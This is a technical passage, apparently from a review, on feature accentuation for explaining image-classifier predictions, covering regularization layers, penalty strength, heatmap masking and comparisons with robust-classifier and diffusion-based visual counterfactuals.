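When Hamblin and colleagues placed the penalty in pixel space, a faint pattern appeared across the whole image, especially in the background, and the photograph's content hardly changed. When they placed it in an early layer, the changes were stronger and concentrated on the relevant objects. For one example, their map of pixel differences from the seed image showed patterned background changes with the pixel penalty and smooth ones with the early-layer penalty.

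Late layers have the opposite problem. Reconstructions by Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that activations in these layers depend little on exact positions, so a penalty there barely increases when an extra head appears in the background. With the penalty in mixed5, near the end of InceptionV1, hallucinations came back.

Hamblin and colleagues found that mixed3a was one of several early layers that gave similarly good results. For AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18, they used the layer closest to a quarter of the way through the network. They note that the best layer seems to depend on where in the network the feature itself lies. No experiment with people compared the layers. The evidence that an early layer is best consists of example pictures and a small effect on path similarity, a measure of how normally the network processes an image.

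An early-layer penalty would probably not be enough by itself to prevent adversarial noise. The layer mixed3a has about 200,000 activations for a 224×224 image, more than the number of pixel values. Tiny shifts in these activations, like tiny shifts in pixels, could add up to a large change in a logit. This fits the comparison of parameterizations, in which optimizing pixels produced adversarial noise despite the penalty.

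### How strong the penalty should be

For a given image and feature, only a limited range of λ is useful. If λ is very large, the result looks the same as the seed image. If it is very small, the result looks the same as if there were no penalty. Hamblin and colleagues call this useful range the "sensitive region". Within it, raising λ gradually moves the result from the unpenalized version back to the seed image.

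To find this region without looking at pictures, they used the distance in the regularization layer as a substitute for visible change. For an iguana accentuated towards "terrapin", both the distance and the image's appearance stop changing at the extremes of λ. One can therefore measure the distance at a tiny λ and at a huge one, then search for a λ that gives a distance between the two.

The researchers tested whether this search is necessary for every image, using 50 random images and two networks, InceptionV1 and VGG11. They accentuated each image towards its second-highest logit, with values of λ from one millionth to one million, and rescaled each image's distances to run from 0 to 1. The curves differed between the two networks, but the 50 images' curves lay much closer together within each network. A user can thus choose λ once for a given network and layer and reuse it across images.

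The second-highest logit always belongs to a class that the network scores fairly high for the image, and the test did not include weakly active classes or hidden units. The rescaling also hides how far each image moved, so the same λ can look right for two photographs even if one changes much more than the other. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the feature. If the vector v becomes ten times longer, every response becomes ten times larger, which has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. This may be why the settings differ so much between experiments: Hamblin and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for single units, and values up to 10 for logits. Users who accentuate arbitrary directions should first scale them to the same length.

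Hamblin and colleagues do not derive the sensitive region from their formula, but a rough calculation suggests why it has an upper edge. Let δ be the change in the activations of the regularization layer, and let g be the gradient of the feature's response with respect to those activations. For small changes, the response rises by about g·δ, so the optimization maximizes

g·δ − λ‖δ‖

Among all changes of a given length d, the best one points in the direction of g and raises the response by ‖g‖d. The score then changes by

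(‖g‖ − λ) d

If λ is larger than ‖g‖, this is negative for every d above zero, so the best choice is no change. If λ is smaller than ‖g‖, the score keeps rising with d until the approximation stops holding, for example because the response levels off. So the optimum jumps from no change to a substantial change as λ falls below ‖g‖.

With a squared penalty, the score would change by ‖g‖d − λd², which is largest at d = ‖g‖/(2λ), a distance that is never zero, however large λ is. If ‖g‖ = 2 and λ = 3, the unsquared penalty doesn't change the image, while the squared one moves it by a third of a unit, perhaps too little for anyone to see. The unsquared norm therefore suits a method that is meant to produce either a visible change or none.

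The calculation also fits the finding that λ depends more on the network than on the image, if the typical size of g varies more between networks than between photographs. It may also partly explain why the changes are local. The penalty applies to each crop separately, so λ can exceed the threshold in a crop that shows only background, where the terrapin logit's gradient is probably small, but not in a crop of the iguana's head. The threshold is only approximate, though. Changes to an image cannot produce every possible δ, which lowers the threshold, and an optimizer with a fixed step size will hover around the photograph instead of resting exactly on it. If an accentuation looks no different from the seed image, the user should try a smaller λ before concluding anything about the feature.

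The learning rate can also ruin a result. Hamblin and colleagues warn that a rate that works for noise-seeded pictures may be too large for accentuation, and show this for the "hummingbird" logit at two rates. At the larger rate, the image moved far from the photograph in the first few steps and never came back. The current image and the seed image are identical at the start, so the distance between them is zero. The gradient of the distance is undefined there, and software normally sets it to zero, so the first step follows the feature alone. Because Adam ignores the size of the gradient, the length of that step depends only on the learning rate. A large first step does no harm to noise, which has nothing to preserve, but it can destroy the detail in a photograph that the explanation is supposed to be about.

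### Suppressing a feature or aiming for a level

The same loop can weaken a feature. As Prince, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*, point out, this only takes a change of sign in the feature term:

−f_v(x) − λ ‖f_r(x) − f_r(x₀)‖

The penalty for distance from the photograph keeps its minus sign, since otherwise the optimization would be rewarded for moving as far from it as possible. The result shows which changes lower the response. A pattern that excites the feature may fade, or one that inhibits it may appear, and these are different kinds of evidence.

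Other researchers have aimed for levels between the two extremes. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 11 versions of each of 10 photographs. A model predicted that these versions would enhance, maintain or suppress the response of a recorded neuron. In *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, Wang (2025) describes a larger experiment with 11 target levels, ranging from below to above the responses that natural images produce. A graded series is more demanding than a single maximum because the response has to follow the intended order at every level.

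*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) separates excitation from inhibition within one photograph. A feature's response can be near zero because nothing in the image affects it or because strong excitation and inhibition cancel out. The method selects images of the second kind and computes how much each activation in an earlier layer raises or lowers the response. It then treats the upward contributions as one feature and the downward contributions as another, and maximizes them separately, starting from either noise or the photograph. Starting from the photograph produces one picture that exaggerates what excites the feature and another that exaggerates what inhibits it, whereas accentuating the total response would mix the two.

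## What does an accentuated image say about one prediction?

Hamblin and colleagues want the places that change in an accentuated image to show where in the photograph a feature responded, and the way they change to show what it responded to. Interpreting the image this way works for some photographs but fails badly for others.

### Between a heatmap and a feature visualization

Accentuation lies between the two older tools. The value of λ determines whether the output stays at the seed image or approaches an ordinary feature visualization that started from a photograph.

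The link to heatmaps is in the first step. Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient of a class score for both their class pictures and their heatmaps. Suppose someone follows this gradient uphill from the photograph x₀, adjusting pixels directly with step size η. If w is the gradient at x₀, the image after one step is

x₁ = x₀ + ηw

so the change is ηw. The largest absolute change among each pixel's color channels gives exactly Simonyan and colleagues' heatmap, multiplied by η. The distance penalty plays no part yet, because the image has not moved.

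The actual first step of accentuation follows a smoother version of this map, because it averages the gradient over 16 noisy crops and the Fourier weights then favor broad waves over fine ones. The heatmap discards the sign of the gradient, but accentuation keeps it, so a patch of skin gets lighter in some places and darker in others. Each later step computes a new gradient for the current image. After 100 steps, the small changes may add up to something a person can recognize, such as scales or the edge of a shell.

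Fel and colleagues used the same link to add location information to the pictures they made from noise with MACO. The optimization already computes a gradient for every pixel at each step, so they average these gradients over the run and turn the average into a transparency map. The map hides the parts of the picture that the optimization hardly changed. If the optimization started from a photograph, such a map would show where it made changes, which may differ from where the feature responded in the original.

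### The school-bus problem

An explanation of a prediction has to be about what the image already contains, but the gradient describes the effect of possible changes to the image. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, for example, pixel i contributes w_i x_i, but the gradient at that pixel is w_i for every photograph. Gradient ascent therefore makes the same first change to a photograph full of the feature as to one without it.

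In a real network, accentuation can change an image more when the feature is absent than when it is present. Hamblin and colleagues point out that an image that already exemplifies a feature perfectly is at a local optimum, so accentuation leaves it as it is, while an unrelated image changes a great deal. They accentuated the iguana photograph towards the logits that it inhibits most in InceptionV1, including "school bus", and the picture changed substantially. This change does not show that the network detected something bus-like in the iguana, because the photograph lowers the school-bus logit.

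Suppose a photograph of a school bus has a logit of 20 for the school bus class and −5 for the iguana class, and the optimization can raise both to about 22. The school bus logit gains 2 and the iguana logit gains 27, so ranking the classes by gain would put iguana far ahead.

An image that does not change is also hard to interpret, because the feature may already be fully present or λ may be too high for this image. Checking the original response helps, since a logit of 20 suggests the feature is already present and one of −5 suggests it is not. But a single number doesn't show which region of the image produced it, so Hamblin and colleagues reintroduce the heatmap.

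### Masking the result with a heatmap

An attribution map for the seed image serves as an opacity mask over the accentuated image. The mask hides regions that had little influence on the feature's response in the seed image, even if the optimization changed them a lot.

The usual way of scaling a heatmap would defeat this purpose. It stretches each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, which guarantees a bright spot in every image. This would dim some of the bananas in a photograph full of them and amplify the faint values in a photograph without any, so the two maps could look alike.

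Hamblin and colleagues scale across many images instead. They compute the maps of the same feature for a whole sample of photographs and put all the values into one ordered list, v. Let P(v, p) be the value at the p-th percentile of that list. The user chooses two percentiles, p₁ and p₂, and each value u in a map then gets the opacity

- 0, if u ≤ P(v, p₁)
- (u − P(v, p₁)) / (P(v, p₂) − P(v, p₁)), if u lies between the two percentile values
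- 1, if u ≥ P(v, p₂)

Suppose that for the "banana" logit the 80th percentile is 2 and the 99th is 10, and that the user chooses these two.

| Photograph | Attribution value | Opacity, scaled within the image | Opacity, scaled across images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas everywhere | 9 (its lowest) | 0 | 0.875 |
| Bananas everywhere | 11 (its highest) | 1 | 1 |
| Iguana, no bananas | 0.1 (its lowest) | 0 | 0 |
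| Iguana, no bananas | 0.5 (its highest) | 1 | 0 |

Scaling across images leaves almost the whole banana picture visible and hides the iguana completely.

Any attribution method can supply the map. For logits, Hamblin and colleagues used Grad-CAM and enlarged its coarse map to the size of the image. For a hidden channel, they used the channel's own activation map. A channel's response is the sum of the entries in that map, so each entry is exactly its position's contribution. Grad-CAM only approximates each position's contribution to a logit.

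The mask depends on the sample of photographs. If the sample contained only reptiles, the highest values for "school bus" would be tiny, the percentiles would fall with them, and the iguana's faint values could be high enough to stay visible. The mask also selects only by location, so if it leaves the iguana's head visible, it shows whatever the optimization drew there. The terrapin logit might have responded to the outline of the head, while the optimization added scales inside the outline because that raised the logit more easily.

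### Wrong labels and hidden channels

The same doubt applies to the barber shop that InceptionV1 labels a truck. If the curtain stays visible under the Grad-CAM mask, it probably supported the truck logit in the original photograph. Hamblin and colleagues explain the error by saying the network mistook the curtain's wrinkles for a truck's side. But the curtain may have raised the logit through its color, or by being a large flat surface, and gradient ascent could still have turned it into the side of a truck because that raises the logit efficiently. Coincidence is somewhat less likely in the archery photograph, because the arrows' orange tips and gray shafts match two parts of a chainsaw in both color and arrangement.

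A misclassification also depends on two logits, those of the wrong class and the correct one. When a network labels a barbershop as a truck, the truck logit may have been ordinary and the barbershop logit unusually low, perhaps because no barber's chair was in view. Hamblin and colleagues amplify only the wrong class, which cannot reveal this. Their definition of a feature also covers the difference between the two logits, which is the response of a vector with 1 for "truck", −1 for "barbershop" and 0 elsewhere. Accentuating that difference would show what favors one class over the other.

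For hidden channels, *Feature Accentuation* amplifies the same channel in several photographs to show the different forms a feature takes in real scenes. Another example amplifies a unit that responds to knots. The method works for any direction in a layer, including the concepts that CRAFT extracts. It should be most useful for odd cases like the spoon that excites a dog-fur unit, where amplifying the unit might show whether the metal's texture or its color is what resembles fur. Most people can judge whether the curtain has come to resemble a truck, but they have no such standard for a hidden channel, because it has no name.

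### What would show that the story is right?

An accentuated image can suggest a more specific experiment than a heatmap. Covering the barber's curtain would test whether the curtain mattered, which the heatmap already indicates. The accentuation implies that the wrinkles mattered, so a better test is to smooth them out while keeping the curtain's size and color. If this explanation is right, the truck logit should fall, and by more than it does after an equally large edit elsewhere in the shop. For the archery photograph, the test is to paint the orange tips gray and see whether the chainsaw logit drops.

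Editing one photograph can introduce artifacts, so it helps to test the hypothesis on many images. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) had a language model agent do this. The agent proposes an attribute that a vision model might rely on, tests this by generating and editing images, and records the vision model's scores. As a final check, it generates one set of images with the attribute and one without, and the average scores of the two sets have to differ clearly. In one case, the agent first concluded that a model recognized teddy bears by their educational settings. That conclusion failed the check, and the images suggested that the model was responding to direct interaction with a child. The same procedure could compare barber shops with wrinkled and smooth curtains, but it would test how the classifier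 treats barber shops in general, so it would support the explanation of one photograph only indirectly.

The strictest test uses a network whose reason for a prediction is known because researchers planted it. Li and colleagues built 130 such models, with 18 types of dependency. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on images in which an irrelevant signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) marked one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to images of other classes switched the prediction to the marked class more than 85% of the time. Heatmaps could confirm a visible signal, such as the tag, to someone who already knew to look for it, but they also sometimes pointed to the signal in networks that did not use it. In an experiment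 with 200 participants, no type of explanation helped people who had not heard about possible irrelevant signals. Among those who had, only a concept-based method helped, and only with visible signals.

Accentuation could be tested the same way, with the planted signal as the right answer. The barber shop and the archery scene have no planted signal to check against. Hamblin and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and a person who has read the label "truck" already expects to find a truck in the image.

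They did run a weaker check, which earlier researchers had proposed for heatmaps. An explanation should change if random numbers replace the network's weights. They accentuated a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards its four most active logits, while randomizing more and more layers. At first the picture moved towards seemingly random targets instead of the intended birds. With further randomization, the penalty dominated and the photograph stopped changing. The accentuations therefore depend on what the network has learned, which is not true of every heatmap method. But passing this check doesn't show that an interpretation of the curtain is right.

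A network may also respond to a photograph partly because something is missing from it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What is Missing?* on classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer before the class scores, they took the 100 images that excited it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In the network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with the kind of patch that excites the channel least. The strong responses therefore depended partly on the absence of that pattern. In a few channels they examined more closely, the inhibiting patterns often came from closely related classes, such as another breed of dog.

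The truck logit may have been high partly because nothing in the shop suppressed it. A heatmap can't mark a suppressing object that isn't in the image, and accentuating the image to raise the truck logit won't add one. Hesse and colleagues find patterns that suppress a response by searching for what minimizes it. In accentuation, the equivalent is to reverse the sign of the feature term and see whether a new pattern appears as the truck logit falls.

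### When staying close to the photograph hides the cause

Hamblin and colleagues acknowledge that exposing a spurious feature may require moving the picture away from the original image, which their method penalizes.

Suppose a network assigns X-rays to a class because of a hospital tag. If an X-ray has the tag, accentuation can amplify it in place. If it doesn't, unpenalized gradient ascent might reveal the shortcut by drawing a tag in an empty corner. The penalty discourages this because a new tag's edges add distance in an early layer. Even if a tag did appear, the mask would hide it, since the empty corner contributed little to the original response. The penalty and mask that keep a school bus from appearing on the iguana would therefore also hide this shortcut.

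Hiding the tag is reasonable if the user only wants to know what in this X-ray supported the class. But the absence of a feature can also support a class. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on images of skin lesions in which every benign case had a colorful patch. They then used a standard correction to stop the network from treating the patch as evidence of a benign lesion. When they moved the patches to the malignant images, the corrected network classified only 17% of those images correctly, because it still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Correcting for the absence too raised this to 43%. An accentuation that never draws the patch would not reveal this reliance on its absence. Users who suspect a shortcut should also run the optimization without the mask and with a much smaller λ. They should treat whatever appears as a hypothesis about the network and test it separately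 for the photograph.

### Other ways to explain one response

Several other methods avoid the school-bus problem by starting from what is active in the photograph.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) keeps the heatmap but splits it by concept. It extends a method that distributes a score backward through the layers to the pixels while preserving the total. Restricting the backward flow to one channel gives a heatmap of that channel's part in the prediction. For simplicity, the paper assumes that each channel stands for exactly one concept, but this fails for units like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and car fronts.

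Another approach explains an odd image by finding a typical one that resembles it. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues used it in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) to study neurons in macaque monkeys that respond mainly to bodies but also to some objects. They fitted a model that predicts a neuron's response as a weighted sum of a network's activations. To compare an object with a body, they multiplied each image's activations by these weights and took the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. Suppose the object has activations (3, 4, 10), the body has (4, 3, 0), and the weights are (1, 1, 0). The ordinary similarity is about 0.43, but the weighted similarity is 0.96, because the activation that differs most has a weight of zero. The method picks the most similar body and highlights the regions in both images that produce the activations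 they share.

Lappe and colleagues scale the highlights so that their total intensity cannot exceed the similarity. If no body resembles the object, the map stays faint. Hamblin and colleagues get the same behavior by scaling across images. For the iguana, Lappe and colleagues' approach would pick the terrapin photograph that shares the most relevant features with it and highlight the shared parts. It wouldn't alter the iguana, so it couldn't draw a shell on it. But people would still have to work out whether the highlighted regions share a texture, a shape or a color. The calculation also squares the weights, so the map can highlight a shared feature that lowers the response.

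To explain one prediction, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, score each neuron in a layer by its activation times the average gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. An inactive neuron scores zero. They then synthesize a picture from scratch that excites the six highest-scoring neurons, and use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find the phrases that best describe it.

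Yamauchi and colleagues give the example of a water snake that a classifier labeled a stick insect. The phrases for "stick insect" included "slender antennae", and they infer that the classifier mistook twig-like fragments in the background for an insect's limbs. The synthesized picture isn't linked to particular places in the photograph, so their explanation about the twigs is a guess. Accentuation could test it, because it would either alter the twigs or leave them unchanged. They also checked whether a classifier gives the synthesized picture the same label as the photograph, and ResNet-50 did so for 92% of the pictures. But a good picture of any stick insect would pass this check, whether or not it shows what the classifier responded to in the photograph. Yamauchi and colleagues note that a plausible description may not match the evidence that the classifier used.

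Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, edit a real image, as accentuation does, but through its activations. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. If h is the list of activations for one patch of the image, z the strength of a feature there, and w the feature's direction, the edited activations are

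h + (γ − 1) z w

A separate decoder network turns them back into a picture. With γ = 1 nothing changes, a larger γ strengthens the feature, and a smaller one weakens it. If the feature is absent from a patch, z is 0 and no value of γ can add it, so the formula cannot add the school bus. In one example, typical photographs suggested that a feature had to do with birds' pale tails, or perhaps with their pose or flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail feathers whiter.

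To test such explanations, Gu and colleagues had a language model predict which of two similar new photographs would excite a feature more. For bird photographs and features from the vision transformer DINOv3, the language model was right 73.0% of the time when given photographs that excite the feature strongly or weakly, and 74.8% of the time when also given the edited pictures. Adding the edited pictures improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of network and dataset, and slightly reduced it in the other.

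The decoder can add its own details, which accentuation avoids by using only the network under study. Turning a feature up or down for individual patches moved its measured response in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Accentuation measures the response on the changed image at every step, so a user can at least confirm that the feature responds more strongly to the final image than to the original photograph.

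## How do robust classifiers and image generators produce similar pictures?

Feature accentuation produces visible changes with an ordinary classifier by restricting how the optimization can change the image. Other researchers got similar pictures by training the classifier to resist small alterations of its input, or by adding an image generator that draws the changes. They usually wanted a visual counterfactual, a minimally changed version of an image that the classifier assigns to a chosen other class.

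### Changing a decision or amplifying a response

A counterfactual image illustrates a statement such as "the classifier would call this horse a zebra if it had stripes". According to *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022), the classifier has to give the target class a high probability, and the image has to look real and should differ from the original only as much as the new class requires. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial attacks by whether people can make sense of the changes.

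Written in the same notation, a counterfactual maximizes

a log p_y(x) − b d(x, x₀)

and accentuation maximizes

f_v(x) − λ ‖f_r(x) − f_r(x₀)‖

Here p_y(x) is the probability of the target class y, d is a distance from the seed image x₀, and a and b are constants that balance the two terms. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues use the sum of absolute pixel differences for d, while accentuation measures distance in an early layer.

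The first terms differ more than they seem to. Suppose that only two classes matter, "terrapin" and "iguana", with logits s_t and s_i, and that p is the probability of "terrapin". The gradient of log p is then

(1 − p) (∇s_t − ∇s_i)

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the image. The optimization weakens the evidence for "iguana" as well as strengthening the evidence for "terrapin". If the iguana photograph has logits of 16 for "iguana" and 12 for "terrapin", removing iguana features until their logit drops below 12 would change the decision without adding any terrapin feature. The factor 1 − p also shrinks towards zero once the classifier favors "terrapin", so the push fades. Accentuation follows ∇s_t alone and keeps pushing whatever the classifier decides.

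Accentuation and counterfactuals therefore explain different things about an error. When InceptionV1 labels a barber shop a truck, accentuation amplifies the truck logit, which is already the highest. A counterfactual would show how the image would have to change for the classifier to label it a barbershop. Accentuation can also target any direction in any layer, while a counterfactual in the strict sense needs a class.

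Accentuation can still make counterfactuals, by amplifying a class other than the predicted one. In *Feature Accentuation*, Hamblin and colleagues say theirs are the first high-quality counterfactuals made for ordinary classifiers without a generator. But their objective doesn't require the classifier's decision to change, so a user has to check separately whether it did.

### Training a classifier against its worst case

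An invisible change can be enough to switch an ordinary classifier's answer, which makes counterfactuals for such classifiers hard to produce. Adversarial training removes much of this weakness. Its objective is

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where θ stands for the classifier's weights, δ is a change to the training image x, ε limits the size of that change, and the loss L is large when the classifier does badly on the correct label y. The inner maximization looks for the small change that hurts the classifier most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the classifier does well even then. In practice, each training step first alters the images by a few steps of gradient ascent on the loss and then updates the weights on the altered images.

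A classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of pixels, w·x, again shows why this affects the gradient. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, they can lower the score for the correct class by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose ε is 8/255, about 0.031, and 10,000 background pixels each differ between the classes by only 0.002 on average. With weights of 0.01, these pixels add 0.2 to the score of a typical image, but an attacker can use them to subtract 3.1. If 400 pixels on the animal differ by 0.3 and have the same weights, they add 1.2, and an attacker can use them to subtract only about 0.1. Adversarial training therefore pushes the background weights towards zero and keeps those on the animal. The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights, so it ends up concentrated on the pixels where the classes visibly differ.

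Deep networks are not weighted sums, and researchers disagree about why adversarial training affects them similarly. *MAGIC* (2022) mentions two explanations. One is that the training makes classifiers learn more high-level features, so one can reconstruct an image from their activations. The other is that it keeps the gradients closer to the set of natural images. The effect itself is well established. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) cites findings that the gradients of adversarially robust models show features of a class that people can recognize.

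Santurkar, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this to generate and edit images with classifiers. They trained one robust classifier per dataset, only to classify, and then changed its input to raise class scores. This was enough to generate images, fill in missing regions, translate one kind of image into another, sharpen low-resolution images and support interactive editing. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained classifiers to be robust on images from both inside and outside the training distribution, and found that this improved explanations. Both approaches measured distance in pixels, as Hamblin and colleagues' first attempts did, but the robust gradients made the changes visible.

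Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, found that existing techniques of this kind still made spurious changes to the background. Their answer was a different limit on the total change. They maximize the probability of the target class inside an l₁.₅ ball, which means that

(|δ₁|^1.5 + |δ₂|^1.5 + …)^(2/3) ≤ r

for a chosen radius r. The exponent determines how the optimization spends its budget. With the ordinary straight-line distance (exponent 2), the best small change to each pixel is proportional to its gradient, so a pixel with ten times the gradient changes ten times as much. With 1.5, the change is proportional to the square of the gradient, and the same pixel changes a hundred times as much. The changes become sparser without collapsing onto a single pixel, as they would with an exponent of 1. Boreiko and colleagues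 report subtle changes specific to the target class, and they used them to find ImageNet classifiers that rely on spurious features.

All three methods explain only robust classifiers, which are less accurate than the best ordinary ones. Someone who wants to know why a deployed ordinary classifier made an error can't retrain it to be robust first, because the retrained classifier may not make the same error.

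### Letting a diffusion model draw the change

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues wanted counterfactuals for any ImageNet classifier, so they added a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise from images. To train one, researchers mix a photograph x₀ with random noise e,

x_t = √α_t x₀ + √(1 − α_t) e

where α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, and train a network to predict e. Starting from pure noise and repeatedly removing some of the predicted noise produces a new picture.

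To edit a photograph instead, they add noise to it for 100 of the 200 steps, then remove the noise step by step. The partly noised image keeps some of the original's structure but leaves room for new content. At each removal step, they use the predicted noise to solve the formula above for x₀, which gives a rough clean image. They run the classifier on this image and shift the next step in the direction that raises its confidence in the target class and lowers the pixel distance from the photograph, a method called classifier guidance. They scale the classifier and distance gradients to a fixed length so that the same constants work for different images and classifiers. Their diffusion model was trained without class labels, so the classifier is meant to supply any class-specific content.

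This was not enough for an ordinary classifier. With a Swin transformer, the guided process hardly changed a photograph of a ladybug, yet the probability of "weevil" still reached 0.99. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues therefore use the gradient of a second, robust classifier. If this gradient is within 30 degrees of the first classifier's gradient, they leave it unchanged. Otherwise they rotate it towards the first classifier's gradient until the angle is exactly 30 degrees. The resulting direction still raises the first classifier's score, and the changes to the picture become visible.

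On a robust classifier, where neither method needs this correction, the generator's pictures had a lower FID than those from the sparse method of Boreiko and colleagues (17.6 against 25.6), so they were closer to natural photographs. However, the total pixel change was about 2.5 times as large. Twenty people judged 62.0% of the generator's changes meaningful, against 48.4% for the sparse method, but they judged the sparse method's changes subtle more often (50.6% against 45.0%).

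*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) removed the need for a robust classifier. It optimizes the inputs of Stable Diffusion, a large generator that draws pictures from text. These inputs are the starting noise and the encoded text at each step. The generator turns them into an image, the classifier scores it, and the gradient flows back through both. Since the optimization can reach only images that Stable Diffusion can draw, it tends to avoid adversarial noise. In a user study, people preferred the new counterfactuals in 59.5% of cases and those of the 2022 method in 18.1%. They rated 76.0% of the new pictures realistic, compared with 40.4% of the older ones.

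*DiG-IN* also includes uses beyond counterfactuals:

- To compare two classifiers, the optimization looks for an image to which one gives a high probability for a class and the other a low one. With CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet classifier, it found that CLIP labels a plain waffle a "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table a "wooden spoon". Real photographs of these scenes produced the same errors.
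- Counterfactuals can explain such errors. CLIP mistakes 14% of ImageNet's validation images of viaducts for steel arch bridges. When the optimization changed them until CLIP answered "viaduct", the shape of the arch changed, which suggests that CLIP relies on the shape to separate the two classes.
- To explain a neuron, the optimization starts from a real photograph and raises or lowers the neuron's activation. For a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising it enhanced the sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand.

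The neuron experiments are the closest to accentuation, but their distance penalty protects the object and lets the background change, so it can reveal a shortcut in the background that accentuation's penalty and mask would tend to hide. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein also compared their pictures with those from an earlier "feature attack", which maximizes the same neurons without a generator. The attack reached higher activations, but its pictures mostly showed artificial patterns.

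### The methods of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to make diffusion-based counterfactuals more local and faster. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier's gradient to select the most influential pixels at each step (the top 5% or 10%, depending on the task) and changes only those. It runs more than 30 times faster than DiME, the first diffusion method for counterfactuals. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the image at a single noise level and stops as soon as the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. On photographs of faces, it is about three times faster than MaskDiME, producing 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes. It needs a generator for each dataset, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours to train on four GPUs.

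*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on three pairs of similar ImageNet classes. The table gives the FID (lower is better) and the flip rate (the share of pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class). DVCE is the 2022 method of Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, and RCSB is a 2025 method that changes only a fixed region.

| Method | Sorrel horse and zebra | Persian and Egyptian cat | Cougar and cheetah |
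|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE (2022) | 33.1, 57.8% | 46.6, 98.5% | 46.9, 99.0% |
| RCSB (2025) | 8.0, 94.7% | 23.0, 100% | 17.2, 100% |
| MaskDiME (2026) | 32.5, 99.7% | 36.2, 100% | 37.4, 100% |
| CLEAR (2026) | 24.3, 99.9% | 26.7, 100% | 21.6, 100% |

RCSB produces the most natural pictures, but Guo and colleagues report that it needs about ten times as much memory as MaskDiME. All three newer methods almost always change the decision, so the flip rate hardly distinguishes them any more. It is also a poor test of an explanation, since adversarial noise changes decisions too. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the FID is biased as well, because it rates a picture that keeps most of its original pixels as natural, whatever happens in the rest. They also point out that counterfactuals have no ground truth to check against. None of these comparisons includes accentuation.

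*CLEAR* also measures how often the classifier and the generator pull in opposite directions. At each step, Zeng and colleagues split the classifier's push into a part along the generator's direction and a part at right angles to it. The two conflict when the first part points against the generator's direction. Such conflicts were frequent in all five tasks and became more frequent, though weaker, in the later steps. On smiling and unsmiling faces, keeping the whole conflicting part gave an FID of 4.47, and removing it gave 3.66 but lowered the flip rate to 95.6%. Reducing it in proportion to the conflict gave an FID of 2.18 and a flip rate of 99.6%.

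### Describing features with generated pairs

Generators can also help describe hidden features automatically. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, a workshop study from Microsoft Research, tested this on features that sparse autoencoders had found in vision models. For each feature, they moved an image's representation towards a high and a low value of the feature, and a diffusion model decoded both into pictures. GPT-4.1 wrote a description of the feature from such pairs. The researchers tested each description by having GPT-4.1 use it to judge whether new images contained the feature. The score combines precision and recall, and guessing would score 50%.

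| Images that contrast with the feature | Synthetic faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random real images | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Generated pairs helped slightly on faces and hurt on the other two datasets. Meissen and colleagues' explanation is that a generator can add or remove local features such as glasses and hats, but it is unclear what a satellite image of open water should become without the water. The gain on faces also depended on the language model. When Qwen3-VL wrote the descriptions, random real images did better than generated pairs (66.9% against 64.7%). The same difficulty probably applies to accentuation, which can exaggerate a pair of glasses more easily than a property of the whole scene.

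Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, check each generated picture more strictly. They edit one feature at a time in CLIP's representation and decode the result into a picture. An edit counts only if the real classifier changes its answer on that picture and if, when CLIP encodes the picture again, the intended feature has moved in the intended direction. For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, a feature labeled "tracks" passed this test on 40 images. The pictures showed that the feature represented a central view down a receding track rather than rails in general. Fine-tuning the classifier on such pictures raised its average accuracy across groups of images with and without this cue from 96.4% to 97.2%.

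### Whose knowledge does the picture show?

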